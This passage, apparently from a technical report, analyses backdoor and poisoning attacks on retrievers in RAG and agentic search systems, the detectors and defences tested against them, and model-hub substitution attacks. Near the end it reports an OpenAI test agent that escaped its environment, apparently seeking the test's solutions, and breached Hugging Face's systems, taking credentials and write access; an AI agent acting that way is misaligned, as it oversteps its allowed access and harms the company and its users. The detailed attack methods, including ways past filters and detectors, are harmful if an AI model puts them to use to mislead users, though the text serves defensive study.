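The main experiment covered six language models and 100 questions each from Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS MARCO (which uses questions from the Bing search engine). For each question, Dai and colleagues edited the retriever and planted the instruction along with false passages written as in PoisonedRAG. They then gave the language model the top five texts and a cautious prompt. An attack counted as successful only if the response contained the false answer and not the correct one.

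With Contriever and Natural Questions, GPT-4o mini gave the false answer 94% of the time, 46 points more than under PoisonedRAG, the best earlier attack. Models that reason at length before answering did no better, with rates of 95% for DeepSeek-R1 and 93% for QwQ. The six models averaged 89% on Natural Questions, 85% on HotpotQA and 78% on MS MARCO. The success rates above 90% reported in the paper's abstract hold for four of these 18 combinations of model and dataset.

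Other retrievers were harder to edit well. These results are for GPT-4o mini on Natural Questions.

| Retriever | Best earlier attack | DisarmRAG | Change in ordinary search (nDCG@100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 48% | 94% | −0.2 points |
| Contriever tuned on MS MARCO | 54% | 87% | Not reported |
| SimCSE | 48% | 75% | −0.2 points |
| GTE | 45% | 73% | −2.6 points |

Among the three models whose ordinary search scores appear in the paper, GTE scores highest (45%, against 33% for Contriever and 13% for SimCSE). The edit worked least well on GTE and also did the most damage there. Results for Contriever may therefore make the attack look better than it would on a stronger search model.

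Much of the success comes from the instruction rather than the edited retriever. When the researchers used GASLITE to get the instruction past an unedited retriever, the attack still succeeded 83% of the time. A filter that removed high-perplexity text cut this to 35% but left DisarmRAG at 94%. The edit mainly lets the attacker write the planted instruction in ordinary prose.

Prompting the language models to ignore any instructions inside the passages hardly helped, and the attack still had success rates of 90% to 94% across four models. All four are older than GPT-5.2, but the results from Zhurekbay and colleagues give little reason to expect newer models to do much better by default.

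### What a benchmark score can miss

After a single edit to Contriever, most of the BEIR scores that Dai and colleagues measured stayed within 1% of the original model's, but on FEVER, a fact-checking collection, the mean reciprocal rank fell from 66.0% to 64.0%. When they edited 25 questions into one model, the same measure fell by 5.15 points on HotpotQA. Neither drop would alarm a developer, because untampered variants of a model often differ by more.

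A larger benchmark would not settle the matter. Suppose a backdoor reacts to a share p of all questions, and a tester draws n questions at random. The chance that the test misses every one of them is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If each test question has a one in 100,000 chance of triggering the backdoor, a test with 10,000 questions misses it about 90% of the time. The tester would need roughly 300,000 questions for a 95% chance of including one that triggers it, and would then have to look at that question's results instead of the average.

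Even a benchmark that includes the exact question the attacker chose may not detect DisarmRAG's edit. The benchmark's corpus doesn't contain the attacker's instruction, and the edit barely moves the question's own vector, so the edited retriever should return much the same passages as the original. A good score shows that search works on that corpus, but even a perfect one can't rule out a narrow edit.

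### Combining retrievers and inspecting weights

Many search systems combine an embedding model with BM25, an older method that scores passages by the words they share with the question. Dai and colleagues tested such an ensemble, with the score

r = 0.3 · r_BM25 + 0.7 · r_vector

DisarmRAG still succeeded 90% of the time, which is unsurprising because the vector score has a weight of 0.7 and the word score only 0.3. An instruction with a vector score of 1 and no words in common with the question gets 0.70 overall, just ahead of the 0.69 for a legitimate passage with a word score of 0.9 and a vector score of 0.6.

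They did not combine two embedding models from different publishers. A system that accepted a passage only if both models ranked it fairly high would probably discard the instruction, because an unedited model is unlikely to place it near the question. It would also lose good passages that only one model ranks high.

TrustRAG, a defence that groups the retrieved passages and filters out suspicious ones, limited the original attack to a 22% success rate. The rate rose to 72% after the researchers adapted the instruction to TrustRAG. An attacker who cannot see the victim's system would not know that this change was needed.

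To check the weights, Dai and colleagues calculated the singular values of the edited layers, which measure the strength of the separate directions that make up a matrix. The edited and original models looked the same, and the researchers conclude that the edit leaves no detectable trace in the weights. But the Contriever tuned on MS MARCO also had the same summary values, to two decimal places. Since the test did not detect an entire fine-tuning run, it was unlikely to detect a small edit.

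Subtracting the original weights would be a stronger test, because W′ − W leaves only UVᵀ. Nobody has reported trying this on DisarmRAG, but the detection method in *Watch the Weights* (2025) was perfect on five backdoored language models when it used weight differences. Without the subtraction, it was perfect on two and no better than chance on one.

In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, Bulut (2026) gave a language model a one-page summary of how fine-tuning had changed a model's weights. When fine-tuning had changed all the weights of the main layers, the language model flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and 7 of 320 clean ones. When fine-tuning used a low-rank adapter, which is closer to DisarmRAG's edit, it flagged none of 48 backdoored models. Comparing the original and tuned models' outputs on six ordinary tasks worked better, catching 46 of the 47 backdoored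 models in the first group and 41 of the 48 in the second.

A similar comparison for retrievers would be to embed the whole corpus with both models and list the texts whose vectors moved furthest. DisarmRAG moves the planted instruction's vector, so that text should appear near the top of the list, but this has not been tested.

All these comparisons need a trusted original. A hash is enough to check an exact copy. If the model is a variant tuned for Spanish law, its differences from the original include the legitimate tuning as well as any tampering, and every vector will have changed.

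Some edits can be traced without a copy of the original model. In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) recovered the false fact from a language model's edited weights with up to 99% accuracy, and restored the original answer in up to 94% of cases for the old GPT2-XL and 63% for Qwen2.5. Their tracing method is trained on hundreds of known edits and outputs a word, so it would need substantial changes to work on a retriever, which outputs vectors.

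### What the attacker must arrange in advance

Like the backdoors planted by fine-tuning, DisarmRAG works only if the victim adopts the model and the attacker can add text to the victim's corpus. The victim must also embed the corpus with the edited model. If a team used the edited model only for questions and kept its old index, the attacker's instruction would keep its original embedding and the attack would probably fail.

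The attacker must also choose the questions before publishing the model, but their exact wording matters little. When GPT-4o mini paraphrased each question before the search, the edited retriever still returned the instruction more than 99% of the time, and the attack succeeded for 83% of the Natural Questions set. The training data may explain this. One published example contrasts a chosen question about a television series with one about photosynthesis, which does not teach the model to distinguish the chosen question from closely related ones. Dai and colleagues did not measure how often related questions also trigger the attack, which would affect how easily a tester could find it by chance.

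One edited model can target several questions, but the attack's success rate on Natural Questions fell from 90% with five questions to 78% with 25. The attack suits someone who wants to corrupt the answer to a common question, such as what a bank's telephone number is. It is poorly suited to attacking a research team whose questions outsiders can't predict. The attacker can keep uploading new versions that target other questions, as Dai and colleagues point out, but version pinning blocks those updates.

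### Editing for a hundred questions at once

Edits can exceed the limit of 25 questions. *Conflict-Aware Retriever Editing for Knowledge Injection Attacks on LLM-Based RAG Systems* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, June 2026) presents CareAttack, which edits a retriever for 100 questions together, using two newer retrievers, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B and bge-m3.

CareAttack needs no editor network. For each chosen question i, it records the signal kᵢ that enters a late layer, and works out the change rᵢ in that layer's output that would move the question towards the attacker's passages and away from honest competitors. It then looks for one weight change ΔW that satisfies

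ΔW kᵢ ≈ rᵢ for every i

as closely as possible, with a penalty on large changes. This is a least-squares problem with a direct solution. Two questions conflict if their signals are similar but they need opposing changes. The method puts such questions into separate groups, solves each group, and removes the parts of the solutions that oppose each other before adding them up. A repair stage then adjusts the edited weights so that other questions rank passages as they did before.

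The edit changed 1.58% of Qwen3's weights. The average number of the attacker's passages in the top five rose from 2.65 to 4.93 on Natural Questions and from 1.87 to 4.84 on MS MARCO. The figures for bge-m3 were similar. But PoisonedRAG, which rewords the passages, reached 4.57 and 4.29 with the unedited Qwen3 retriever, so the edit again mainly lets the attacker avoid planting odd-looking text. Handling conflicts adds little, since MEMIT, an older editing method that ignores them, reached 4.90 and 4.86.

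| | DisarmRAG | CareAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Main movement | The instruction, towards the question | The question, towards false passages |
| Questions in one model | Up to 25 tested | 100 |
| Text to plant | An instruction and false passages | False passages, or none if suitable text is already in the corpus |
| Language models tested | Six, told to check the passages | LLaMA-7B and Mistral-7B, asked for a concise answer |

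An attacker may not need to plant any passages, which would remove one obstacle. Liu and colleagues give the example of a shopping platform that favours certain products already in its catalogue, but all their experiments used inserted passages.

The CareAttack experiments also tested the answers under conditions that favored the attack. Both language models date from 2023, and the prompt asked for concise answers, the instruction that made models easiest to mislead in experiments by Dai and colleagues. On Natural Questions, LLaMA-7B gave the false answer 86% of the time and Mistral-7B 98%, but these figures don't show how well CareAttack would work against a cautious prompt.

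Side effects on other questions looked tiny, but the measure can hide them. Liu and colleagues compared the average number of correct passages in the top five before and after the edit, so a loss on one question can cancel a gain on another. Comparing results question by question would avoid this. It could also expose the edit on a clean corpus, since CareAttack moves the embeddings of the targeted questions themselves, but only if the tester asked one of those hundred questions.

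Further training does not reliably remove the edit. After Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the edited Qwen3 retriever on clean pairs that excluded the chosen questions, it still returned an average of 4.80 of the attacker's passages on Natural Questions and 4.29 on MS MARCO. A team that adapts a downloaded retriever to its own documents may therefore keep the attacker's edit.

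## A backdoored retriever in a search agent, with an untouched corpus

Unlike nearly all the attacks described so far, the one in *Backdoor in the Loop* (Xu, Hua and Xiao, 2026) does not need a planted document for the retriever to find. The attacker publishes a backdoored retriever and never adds, changes or deletes a document. The victim downloads the retriever, uses it to index a clean corpus and connects it to an uncompromised language model. The paper considers collections such as scientific papers or official technical documentation, which an attacker can download and study but cannot write to. An audit of such a corpus would find no hostile text.

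The attacker still controls which genuine documents the language model receives, but can no longer give it a false claim. In the system Xu and colleagues attacked, the model searches several times for each question, which gives the attacker several chances to mislead it.

### Searching in rounds

In agentic search, a language model (the agent) writes its own search queries, reads the results, and decides whether to search again or answer. In *Search-R1*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained models to do this by rewarding them only for a correct final answer. Whenever the model writes a query between two markers, the surrounding software runs the search and adds the results to the text, and the model continues writing. The loop ends when the model gives an answer or reaches a maximum number of steps.

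Suppose a user asks, "Who is the author of the novel behind *Blade Runner*, and where was that person born?" The agent might first search for "novel that Blade Runner is based on" and then use the result to search for "Philip K. Dick birthplace". An agent can recover from a poor result by searching again, but a poor result can also send it in the wrong direction. *FORGE* (2026), which describes attacks on research agents, makes the same point about evidence that an agent finds early.

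If the trigger is the word "author", the second query no longer contains it. In Search-R1 the retriever receives only the agent's query, so the backdoor would stay inactive in that round. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-R*, send the retriever more than that, and Xu and colleagues attacked their design. Its input in round t is

xₜ = [Q ; qₜ]

where Q is the user's original question, qₜ is the agent's current query, and the semicolon stands for joining the two texts. A trigger in the question therefore reaches the retriever in every round, whatever the agent writes.

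The retriever receives the original question to help it judge whether a passage serves the whole task. In the Agentic-R experiments, leaving the question out lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points on average. A team worried about triggers could omit it, but this would give only partial protection, because agents often copy words from the question into their queries.

### Three choices of a false match

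All three attacks combine ordinary training with a second loss that applies only to questions containing the trigger:

L = L_clean + λ · L_attack

L_attack = −Σₜ log [ exp(s(x̂ₜ, bₜ)/τ) / Σ_d exp(s(x̂ₜ, d)/τ) ]

Here x̂ₜ is the retriever's input in round t when the question contains the trigger, bₜ is the passage the attacker wants ranked first, and d runs over the candidate passages in the training batch. The weight λ sets the strength of the attack. This is the usual contrastive loss with a false match, summed over the rounds of a search. The attacks differ mainly in the choice of bₜ.

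| Attack | Passage that training treats as the match (bₜ) | Intended effect |
|---|---|---|
| Suppress evidence | One that the original retriever ranked near the bottom | The agent never sees what it needs |
| Keep one document in view | The same existing document for every question | The agent reads it in every round |
| Prolong the search | One that a separate model associates with continuing to search | The agent uses more time and computing power |

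In the kettle example, an attacker suppresses evidence by training the retriever to rank the passage on descaling first whenever a question about returns contains the trigger.

Prolonging the search takes more preparation, because the agent decides when to stop and the attacker cannot alter the agent. Xu and colleagues collected recorded searches and trained a scoring model, called a judge, to recognise the passages that agents read just before stopping. They then used the judge's scores to choose the false matches. The judge is not used after the retriever is trained, so the victim never receives it.

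### What happened to the answers

Xu and colleagues tested two retrievers, E5 and the version of Contriever tuned on MS MARCO, on 1,000 questions each from HotpotQA and TriviaQA. The agent was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and the corpus was Wikipedia. For the evidence-suppression attack, they fine-tuned a separate copy of each retriever for each of three triggers ("author", "how" and "##"), using 27,500 clean and 2,752 poisoned examples. The single-document attack used almost the same mixture.

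The clean examples keep ordinary search accurate and may also make the backdoor more reliable. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that poisoned examples that failed to plant a backdoor by themselves could succeed when mixed with clean ones, because the contrast led the model to rely on the trigger. The experiments used language models and an image classifier, so extending the result to retrievers is a guess.

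The main measure is F1, which compares the words of an answer with those of a reference answer. Precision P is the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference, recall R is the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer, and

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

In one HotpotQA example, the correct answer was "North Atlantic Conference" and the agent under attack answered "Northeast-10 Conference". One of the agent's two words matches, so precision is 1/2, recall is 1/3 and F1 is 40%. A wrong answer can earn partial credit, so a score of 25% does not mean that a quarter of the answers were right.

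These are the average F1 scores for the trigger "author" when the attack suppressed evidence.

| Dataset and retriever | Original retriever | Backdoored, no trigger | Backdoored, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, E5 | 55.5% | 54.0% | 25.6% |
| HotpotQA, Contriever | 51.0% | 51.1% | 26.6% |
| TriviaQA, E5 | 72.2% | 72.4% | 46.7% |
| TriviaQA, Contriever | 70.3% | 70.0% | 46.8% |

Across all three triggers, the backdoor changed F1 on clean questions by at most 1.92 points, and the largest change was an improvement. The triggers lowered F1 by 18.8 to 30.9 points. The drop was larger on HotpotQA, which has multi-step questions, probably because a language model can answer many trivia questions from memory. Xu and colleagues do not report the agent's score without search, so it is unclear whether a backdoored search is worse than no search.

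They also do not report what happens when the original retriever receives a question with a stray "author" or "##" in it, so some of the drop could come from the odd wording. A smaller test avoids this problem by giving the original and backdoored retrievers the same 90 ordinary questions that already contained "author", such as "Who is the author of ...?". F1 was 13.9 to 34.7 points lower with the backdoored retrievers. On HotpotQA with E5, exact-match accuracy fell from 43.3% (39 of 90 correct) to 12.2% (11 of 90).

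Users would therefore occasionally trigger this backdoor without any help from the attacker. The word "author" appears in 0.8% of TriviaQA's questions and 3.0% of those in MuSiQue, another set of multi-step questions. If 3% of questions lose 30 points each, the average falls by 0.9 points, which a developer would probably dismiss as noise.

### One cathedral for every question

For the single-document attack, Xu and colleagues chose the Wikipedia text on Pavia Cathedral. For 99.8% to 100% of questions containing the word "author", this text was among the top three results in every round, and it ranked first in more than 99.7% of all rounds. The agent kept changing its queries, but this made almost no difference.

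F1 scores fell by 22.5 to 30.1 points, and some wrong answers seem to come straight from the document, which mentions Leonardo da Vinci and the architect Bramante. The agent answered "Leonardo da Vinci" when asked about the helicopter that carries the US president, and again when asked for a Mexican driver who had finished on a Formula 1 podium. Xu and colleagues picked these examples by hand, so the examples illustrate possible errors but don't show how often they occur.

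A page about a cathedral is harmless, but an attacker could choose an outdated safety notice or a page that recommends a particular product, as long as the victim's corpus already contains it. DisarmRAG can promote any text the attacker writes, but only if the attacker can get that text into the corpus.

An operator may be able to spot this attack without knowing the trigger, because the backdoored retrievers also returned the cathedral document for 1.8% to 2.7% of clean questions, while the original ones never did. In a test with 1,000 varied questions, the document would appear about 20 times. The operator could count how often each document appears in the results and inspect the most frequent ones. However, some documents appear often without a backdoor, and Xu and colleagues did not test such a count. The count would also miss the attack if the attacker chose a document that should appear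 often anyway.

### Longer searches

The attack on search length used separate training runs at three strengths. Each change below is the difference between results for questions with and without the trigger, using the same retriever.

| Strength | Promoted passages | Extra rounds, HotpotQA | Extra rounds, TriviaQA | Change in F1 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Associated with stopping | 16.4% | 24.9% | −12.6 and −9.1 |
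| Medium | Mixed | 49.5% | 72.3% | −27.1 and −20.4 |
| High | Associated with searching on | 78.5% | 87.9% | −28.9 and −24.0 |

At high strength, the average HotpotQA search grew from 2.2 rounds to 4.0 and the average TriviaQA search from 1.5 to 2.9. The agent accumulated 81% to 87% more text. Completion time rose by 80% to 126%, but Xu and colleagues measured it from the start of a large batch of questions, so the increase isn't the extra wait a single user would notice.

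It is unclear how much the judge contributes to the longer searches. At low strength, the attack promoted passages that the judge associated with stopping, yet searches still got longer. The cathedral attack was not designed to affect search length, but it increased the number of rounds by 35% to 59%. An agent tends to keep searching when it does not find what it needs, so any attack that hides the evidence will prolong the search to some extent. The high-strength version lengthened searches more than that, but it also involved more training, so the judge may not explain the whole difference.

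Xu and colleagues seem to overstate their results when they present this as a way to exhaust an agent's budget. The longest search in the high-strength test took 33 rounds, and at most 6 of 1,000 searches exceeded the agent's limit on text length. If 3% of questions contain the trigger and each produces 81% more text, the total amount of text grows by about 2.4%. To increase the bill noticeably, an attacker would need a far more common trigger, which would also make the poor answers easier to notice.

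### What the detectors look for

Version pinning and signatures don't help against this backdoor, or any other that comes from the publisher, so the remaining option is to test the model itself. Feng, Tao and colleagues (2023) point out in *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders* that most backdoor detectors come from image classification and rely on labels such as "stop sign". A retriever outputs vectors, not labels, so Xu and colleagues had to adapt seven detectors before using them.

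Li and colleagues had already tried two of the seven, Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures, on code. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018) assumes that a backdoored network reaches the same output for different reasons on clean and triggered inputs, so its internal activations should form separate groups. The adapted version divides the question vectors into two clusters and flags the smaller one as suspicious.

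Spectral Signatures subtracts the average vector ē from each question's vector e, finds the direction v in which the results vary most, and gives each question the score

((e − ē) · v)²

A trigger predicts the desired output so well that training amplifies its signal inside the network, so triggered questions should lie far out along v. Tran, Li and Mądry proved in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018) that v separates triggered from untriggered questions if the squared distance between the two groups' averages is at least 6σ²/ε, where ε is the triggered share and σ² is an upper limit on the variance within each group. The required distance is about 14σ with 30 triggered questions in 1,000, and about 27σ with 8 in 1,000. The guarantee is therefore harder to meet for a rare trigger, though the method can work at smaller distances.

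Neural Cleanse and PICCOLO try to reconstruct the trigger by searching for an addition to the question that moves the suspect model's vectors a long way but has less effect on a trusted copy. This is difficult because words are discrete, a problem that *Assimilation Matters* (2025) also describes for text encoders. The search therefore adjusts an artificial word vector, and the detector flags questions with words close to it. Xu and colleagues used the same code for both methods, so their similar scores aren't independent confirmation. Dai and colleagues consider reconstruction nearly impossible for DisarmRAG, which reacts to a few whole questions and has no common trigger word to find.

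The other three detectors alter the question. TopK Instability inserts harmless words such as "please" and checks whether the list of results changes. RAP also inserts words but measures how far the vector moves. STRIP joins half of one question to half of another and checks how varied the results are.

Xu and colleagues ran all seven on 1,000 unmodified MuSiQue questions, 30 of which contained "author". They measured AUROC, the chance that a random triggered question gets a higher score than a random clean one. Guessing gives 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%, or 0% if the order is reversed. The table shows the average distance from 50% in percentage points, so the best possible value is 50.

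| Detector | Suppressed evidence | Single document |
|---|---|---|
| Activation Clustering | 41.2 | 35.3 |
| Spectral Signatures | 46.5 | 40.4 |
| Neural Cleanse | 38.2 | 25.0 |
| PICCOLO | 40.0 | 26.7 |
| TopK Instability | 44.6 | 34.0 |
| RAP | 11.4 | 6.3 |
| STRIP | 20.6 | 22.3 |

Spectral Signatures did best of the detectors, although it had found none of the functions Li and colleagues planted. Xu and colleagues also showed that an attacker can conceal the backdoor, making most of the detectors less effective while the attack still works.

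Even without concealment, these numbers overstate how well the detectors work. Measuring the distance from 50 gives a detector the same score whether it ranks triggered questions highest or lowest, but a defender doesn't know which end of the list to distrust. In the cathedral attack, Activation Clustering's distance of 35.3 would imply an average AUROC of 85.3% if it always ranked triggered questions higher. Its actual average was 68.1%, so it must have ranked them lower in some of the 200 runs.

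Because triggers are rare, false alarms can also outnumber correct detections. A threshold that flags 5% of clean questions would flag about 49 here, while only 30 questions contain the trigger.

Xu and colleagues used the detectors to sort questions within a backdoored model, but do not report the same scores for a clean one. This missing control matters more to someone deciding whether to trust a model. Questions containing the word "author" are mostly about books, so a clean retriever may also group them together. A high score is a reason to check what the flagged questions have in common and then test any shared word directly.

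Someone who has the original E5 could go further and test words one by one. Inserting each of 30,000 common words into 20 questions would take 600,000 short embeddings, which is feasible. The words that make the two models' outputs differ most would be the suspected triggers. This test would miss triggers that are phrases or grammatical errors, and nobody in this experiment tried it.

### Why retraining and pruning failed

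If a detector raises suspicion, a team may try to repair the model. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned the backdoored E5 on 27,500 clean pairs for 5 to 30 epochs (passes through the data), although the attacker had needed only two. In a second series, they set the smallest 30% of the weights in the model's linear layers to zero, then fine-tuned it the same way. The table gives the best result from each series, measured by F1 on triggered questions.

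| Treatment | HotpotQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.6% | 46.7% |
| Clean fine-tuning | 25.5% | 47.5% |
| Pruning, then fine-tuning | 25.5% | 47.6% |

Clean questions still scored 23 to 30 points higher. BPO, a removal method borrowed from image classification, did not restore the answers either.

Fine-tuning may have had so little effect because its loss function measures mistakes on clean pairs, and the backdoored model already makes few of those. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, found a more specific reason in image and speech networks. Some neurons reacted to the trigger but stayed inactive on clean inputs, so training on clean data did little to change them. They deleted the neurons that clean inputs hardly activate and then fine-tuned the network. For a speech recogniser, this cut the attack's success rate from 77% to 2%, whereas fine-tuning alone left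 it at 43.5%.

Xu and colleagues tried a different kind of pruning, which removes small weights whether or not they have anything to do with the trigger. Its failure is therefore little evidence against pruning by activity, which remains untested on these retrievers. Pruning by activity is weaker when the backdoor relies on neurons that clean inputs use too. *Fine-Pruning* itself describes an attacker who trains the backdoor this way, and *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses* (2020) found that merely changing the training settings could have the same effect.

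Results from other kinds of model vary too much for a team to predict whether fine-tuning will remove a backdoor. In *You Are the Trigger* (2026), where a particular person's voice activates the backdoor, fine-tuning on clean data reduced the attack's success rate to 2.3% or less in the speech model Whisper-medium, but only from 46.5% to 32.5% in a model built on Qwen2.5-3B. *TARE* (2026) reports that after one fine-tuning defence, attacks succeeded on average 1.5% of the time with backdoors from a standard benchmark and 36.9% of the time with backdoors the researchers installed themselves. *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning* (2023) found image backdoors easier to remove when 10% of the training data was poisoned than when 1% was. The retrievers' backdoors survived fine-tuning even though 9.1% of their training data was poisoned, which is close to the easier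 case.

Pairing triggered questions with their correct passages would probably work better, but the defender would have to know the trigger. If they don't, replacing the retriever is safer than trying to repair it.

### Where the attack may not work

This evidence is limited because it covers only two retrievers and one agent design. Both retrievers are small and older than many current embedding models, and the agent is a small model from 2024. A stronger agent might recognise that a cathedral has nothing to do with helicopters and answer from memory, or tell the user that the search had failed. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can reject an irrelevant document, but they did not test other agents to see how often this happens.

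The attacker also knew a lot about the victim's documents and questions. Xu and colleagues used knowledge of the corpus to select the candidate passages for all three attacks. Their clean training pairs came from the Agentic-R data, which Liu and colleagues had built from the training questions of HotpotQA and TriviaQA. The test questions for the attacks came from the same two datasets. An attacker who targets a public collection such as Wikipedia could arrange something similar, but one who targets a firm's private contracts would know neither the documents nor the usual questions.

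Lack of access to the corpus probably affects the three attacks differently. The single-document attack needs a document that the victim is sure to have, such as a standard or a widely used manual. Suppressing evidence might still work on an unfamiliar corpus if the retriever has learned to rank irrelevant passages highly in general, but the retriever might instead have learned to rank particular kinds of Wikipedia text highly. Xu and colleagues did not train the backdoor on one corpus and test it on another, which would settle this.

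## Replaced models: re-registered names, lookalikes and a breached hub

An attacker who publishes a backdoored retriever has to wait for somebody to choose it. Substitution avoids this wait by replacing a model that the user has already chosen, often a legitimate one, with a different one. In the simplest version, the attacker registers an account name that somebody else has given up, which requires no break-in.

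### How a model's name can change hands

Hugging Face identifies each model by a two-part name, Author/ModelName, such as BAAI/bge-m3. The first part is the name of a user or organisation account, which only one account can hold at a time. The full name points to a repository in Git, a version-control system, that contains the model's weights, its configuration and sometimes code. A program that requests a model by name gets the newest files from whoever holds that name at the time.

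Saraf and Balassiano (2025), of Palo Alto Networks' threat research group Unit 42, showed in *Model Namespace Reuse* that anyone can register an account's name after its owner deletes the account. The new holder can create a repository with the old model's name, and every program that still contains the old Author/ModelName will download from it.

What users notice before a model is replaced depends on how its original owner left. If the owner deleted the account and its models, requests fail with a 404 ("not found") error until somebody re-registers the name. This error is a useful warning if the team that sees it stays suspicious when the model comes back.

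In the other case, an owner transfers a model to another account, for instance after the company is acquired, and Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name to the new one (HTTP status code 307). The redirect works on the website, in the API and in the usual download libraries, so nobody has to change any code. A stranger cannot take the old account's name while the account exists, but if the new owner deletes it, a stranger can register the name and upload a model under the old path. Hugging Face will then serve that model instead of following the redirect. SC Media pointed out that this version is less likely to arouse suspicion, because there is no outage between the original model and the hijacked one.

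A team can check its own list of models for both situations. A name is open to takeover if its author's page no longer exists, whether a request for the model returns an error or redirects to a different author. Even a redirect that still works is therefore a reason to update the name in the code.

### The demonstrations on Google's and Microsoft's platforms

Many companies pick a model from a cloud provider's catalogue, and the provider fetches it from Hugging Face. Google's Vertex AI, a service for building and running models, lets customers deploy Hugging Face models in a few steps. A green check mark means Google has verified that the model will run there.

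Saraf and Balassiano searched Vertex AI's list for models whose authors no longer existed on Hugging Face and found several that Google still listed and verified. They registered one of the abandoned author names, created a model with the old name, and put code in it that opened a reverse shell, a connection that lets an outsider run commands on the machine. When Vertex AI deployed the model, they gained access to the container that ran it. The container was dedicated and had limited scope inside Google's cloud, so the test did not give them access to the rest of the customer's systems.

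The same procedure worked on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, whose catalogue also includes many models from Hugging Face. The researchers gained the permissions of the customer's endpoint, which they describe as an initial way into that customer's Azure environment. They removed the hostile code after both tests.

They also searched GitHub for programs that download models from Hugging Face and checked whether the model authors' names were free to register. Thousands of repositories, some of them well known, contained at least one name that was. Some of these names were default settings, and some were in example notebooks and documentation that people copy from. Kaggle, Google's site for data scientists, also offered several exposed models.

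These demonstrations planted code, which ordinary security monitoring might catch, but a replaced embedding model need not run any hostile code. The original weights are public, so the new holder of the name could download them, train in a backdoor and upload the result. Clop and Teglia's backdoor would suit this purpose because it changes only the questions' vectors, so a victim's existing index, built with the original model, would keep working. The attacker would still need a hostile document in the corpus.

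### What the vendors changed

Saraf and Balassiano reported the problem to Google in February 2025. Google now scans its catalogue daily for models without an author and marks them "verification unsuccessful", which blocks their deployment. This closes most of the gap on Vertex AI, but a daily scan could still miss a name that somebody re-registers within hours of its deletion, unless Google also checks whether the account is the same one as before.

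The researchers also told Microsoft and Hugging Face but report no specific fix by either. In September 2025, they wrote that the risk still existed.

It is unclear whether Hugging Face has since changed its rules on deleted names. According to a reply that appears to come from staff in the public forum thread *Claiming inactive username*, Hugging Face neither removes inactive accounts nor transfers their names. This protects publishers who stop logging in, but not those who delete their accounts. According to an answer in another thread, *How to change your username*, the site may reject a requested name because it is occupied or reserved, but it is not clear from the answer whether deleted names are reserved. A team that depends on a downloaded model should assume that a stranger can still take over a deleted name.

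### Lookalikes

An attacker can also publish a model under a name that resembles the original. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes such a case, which researchers at the AI security company found on 7 May 2026. OpenAI had released a model called Privacy Filter. The account Open-OSS published its own "privacy-filter" and copied OpenAI's description almost word for word, including the link to OpenAI's real documentation. It added only an instruction to run a script, which on Windows computers installed a program that stole passwords, session cookies and cryptocurrency wallets.

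The copy reached first place on Hugging Face's list of trending models in under 18 hours, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes. HiddenLayer considers both numbers almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that liked it, 657 had names in one of two patterns that a program could have generated, such as a first name, a last name and three digits. Hugging Face removed the repository after the report.

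The real number of victims is unknown. The download count still matters because users treat it as a recommendation. Friedman explained that Hugging Face counts file requests rather than people. An attacker can therefore raise the count by requesting the files repeatedly, so a high count does not show that anyone has examined a model.

A second campaign targeted servers instead of people. Antipov (2026) summarises the firm Pluto Security's findings in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*, a report for the Russian news site SecurityLab. From September 2026 an attacker used seven accounts to publish 31 repositories, presented as small test versions of Alibaba's Qwen2 language models. They were meant to reach servers with graphics cards whose owners had switched on a setting that allows Python code supplied with a model to run. The code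 installed a hidden cryptocurrency miner and, in some versions, also opened a reverse shell.

The most popular imitation had 28,412 downloads by 28 October, but it contained no neural network. Anyone who tried to use it would have noticed quickly, but the hostile code would already have run, because it ran before the model was due to load. Testing a model's behaviour therefore protects a team only if the first test runs on an isolated machine with nothing worth stealing on it.

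The hub's automated scanners, from the security companies Protect AI and JFrog, did not help either. They looked for known malware and dangerous file formats and missed what this Python code did. Hugging Face and the Chinese hub ModelScope removed the first wave of accounts after complaints, but 19 new repositories appeared within days. When Antipov wrote on 31 October, a copy of the most popular one was still online under another account.

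The most useful check against a lookalike is to follow the link to the model from the publisher's own website instead of searching the hub for a familiar name. This works less well for a fine-tuned variant by an unknown person, since there may be no website and no original publisher who could confirm that the account is genuine.

### The intrusion of July 2026

A user who chooses the right name and publisher still relies on the hub to send the publisher's files. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous AI agent had breached the company's systems that month through a malicious dataset, collected passwords and keys, and moved through several internal server clusters.

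The agent turned out to come from OpenAI, which was testing its models' hacking ability. According to OpenAI's later summary, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the agent escaped from its test environment and seems to have been looking for the test's solutions. The recovered records cover about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July.

In its first statement, Hugging Face reported no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces (small applications hosted on the site), and said it had verified that its published software packages and container images were clean. In a later summary, it narrowed the customer content involved to five datasets that the agent had read, which appear to be related to the test.

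This is good evidence but not proof, and it comes from the company that was attacked. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, a careful second-hand account, reports that the agent reached a small set of the company's source-code repositories and obtained write permissions. Hugging Face found no unauthorised change that had shipped, but an intruder who wanted to poison models, rather than cheat in a test, might have used the same access differently.

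Users who had recorded the hashes of their models before 9 July could have checked part of this by downloading the files again and comparing. Thousands of machines hold copies of a popular model that can be compared in the same way, so a lasting change to bge-m3 would probably have been noticed. A change is less likely to be noticed if it affects a rarely used variant, or if it lasts two days and reaches only some users.

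### Pinning a model to a commit

Git records each saved state of a repository as a commit, and gives the commit a hash. In outline,

commit hash = H(file tree, previous commit, author, date, message)

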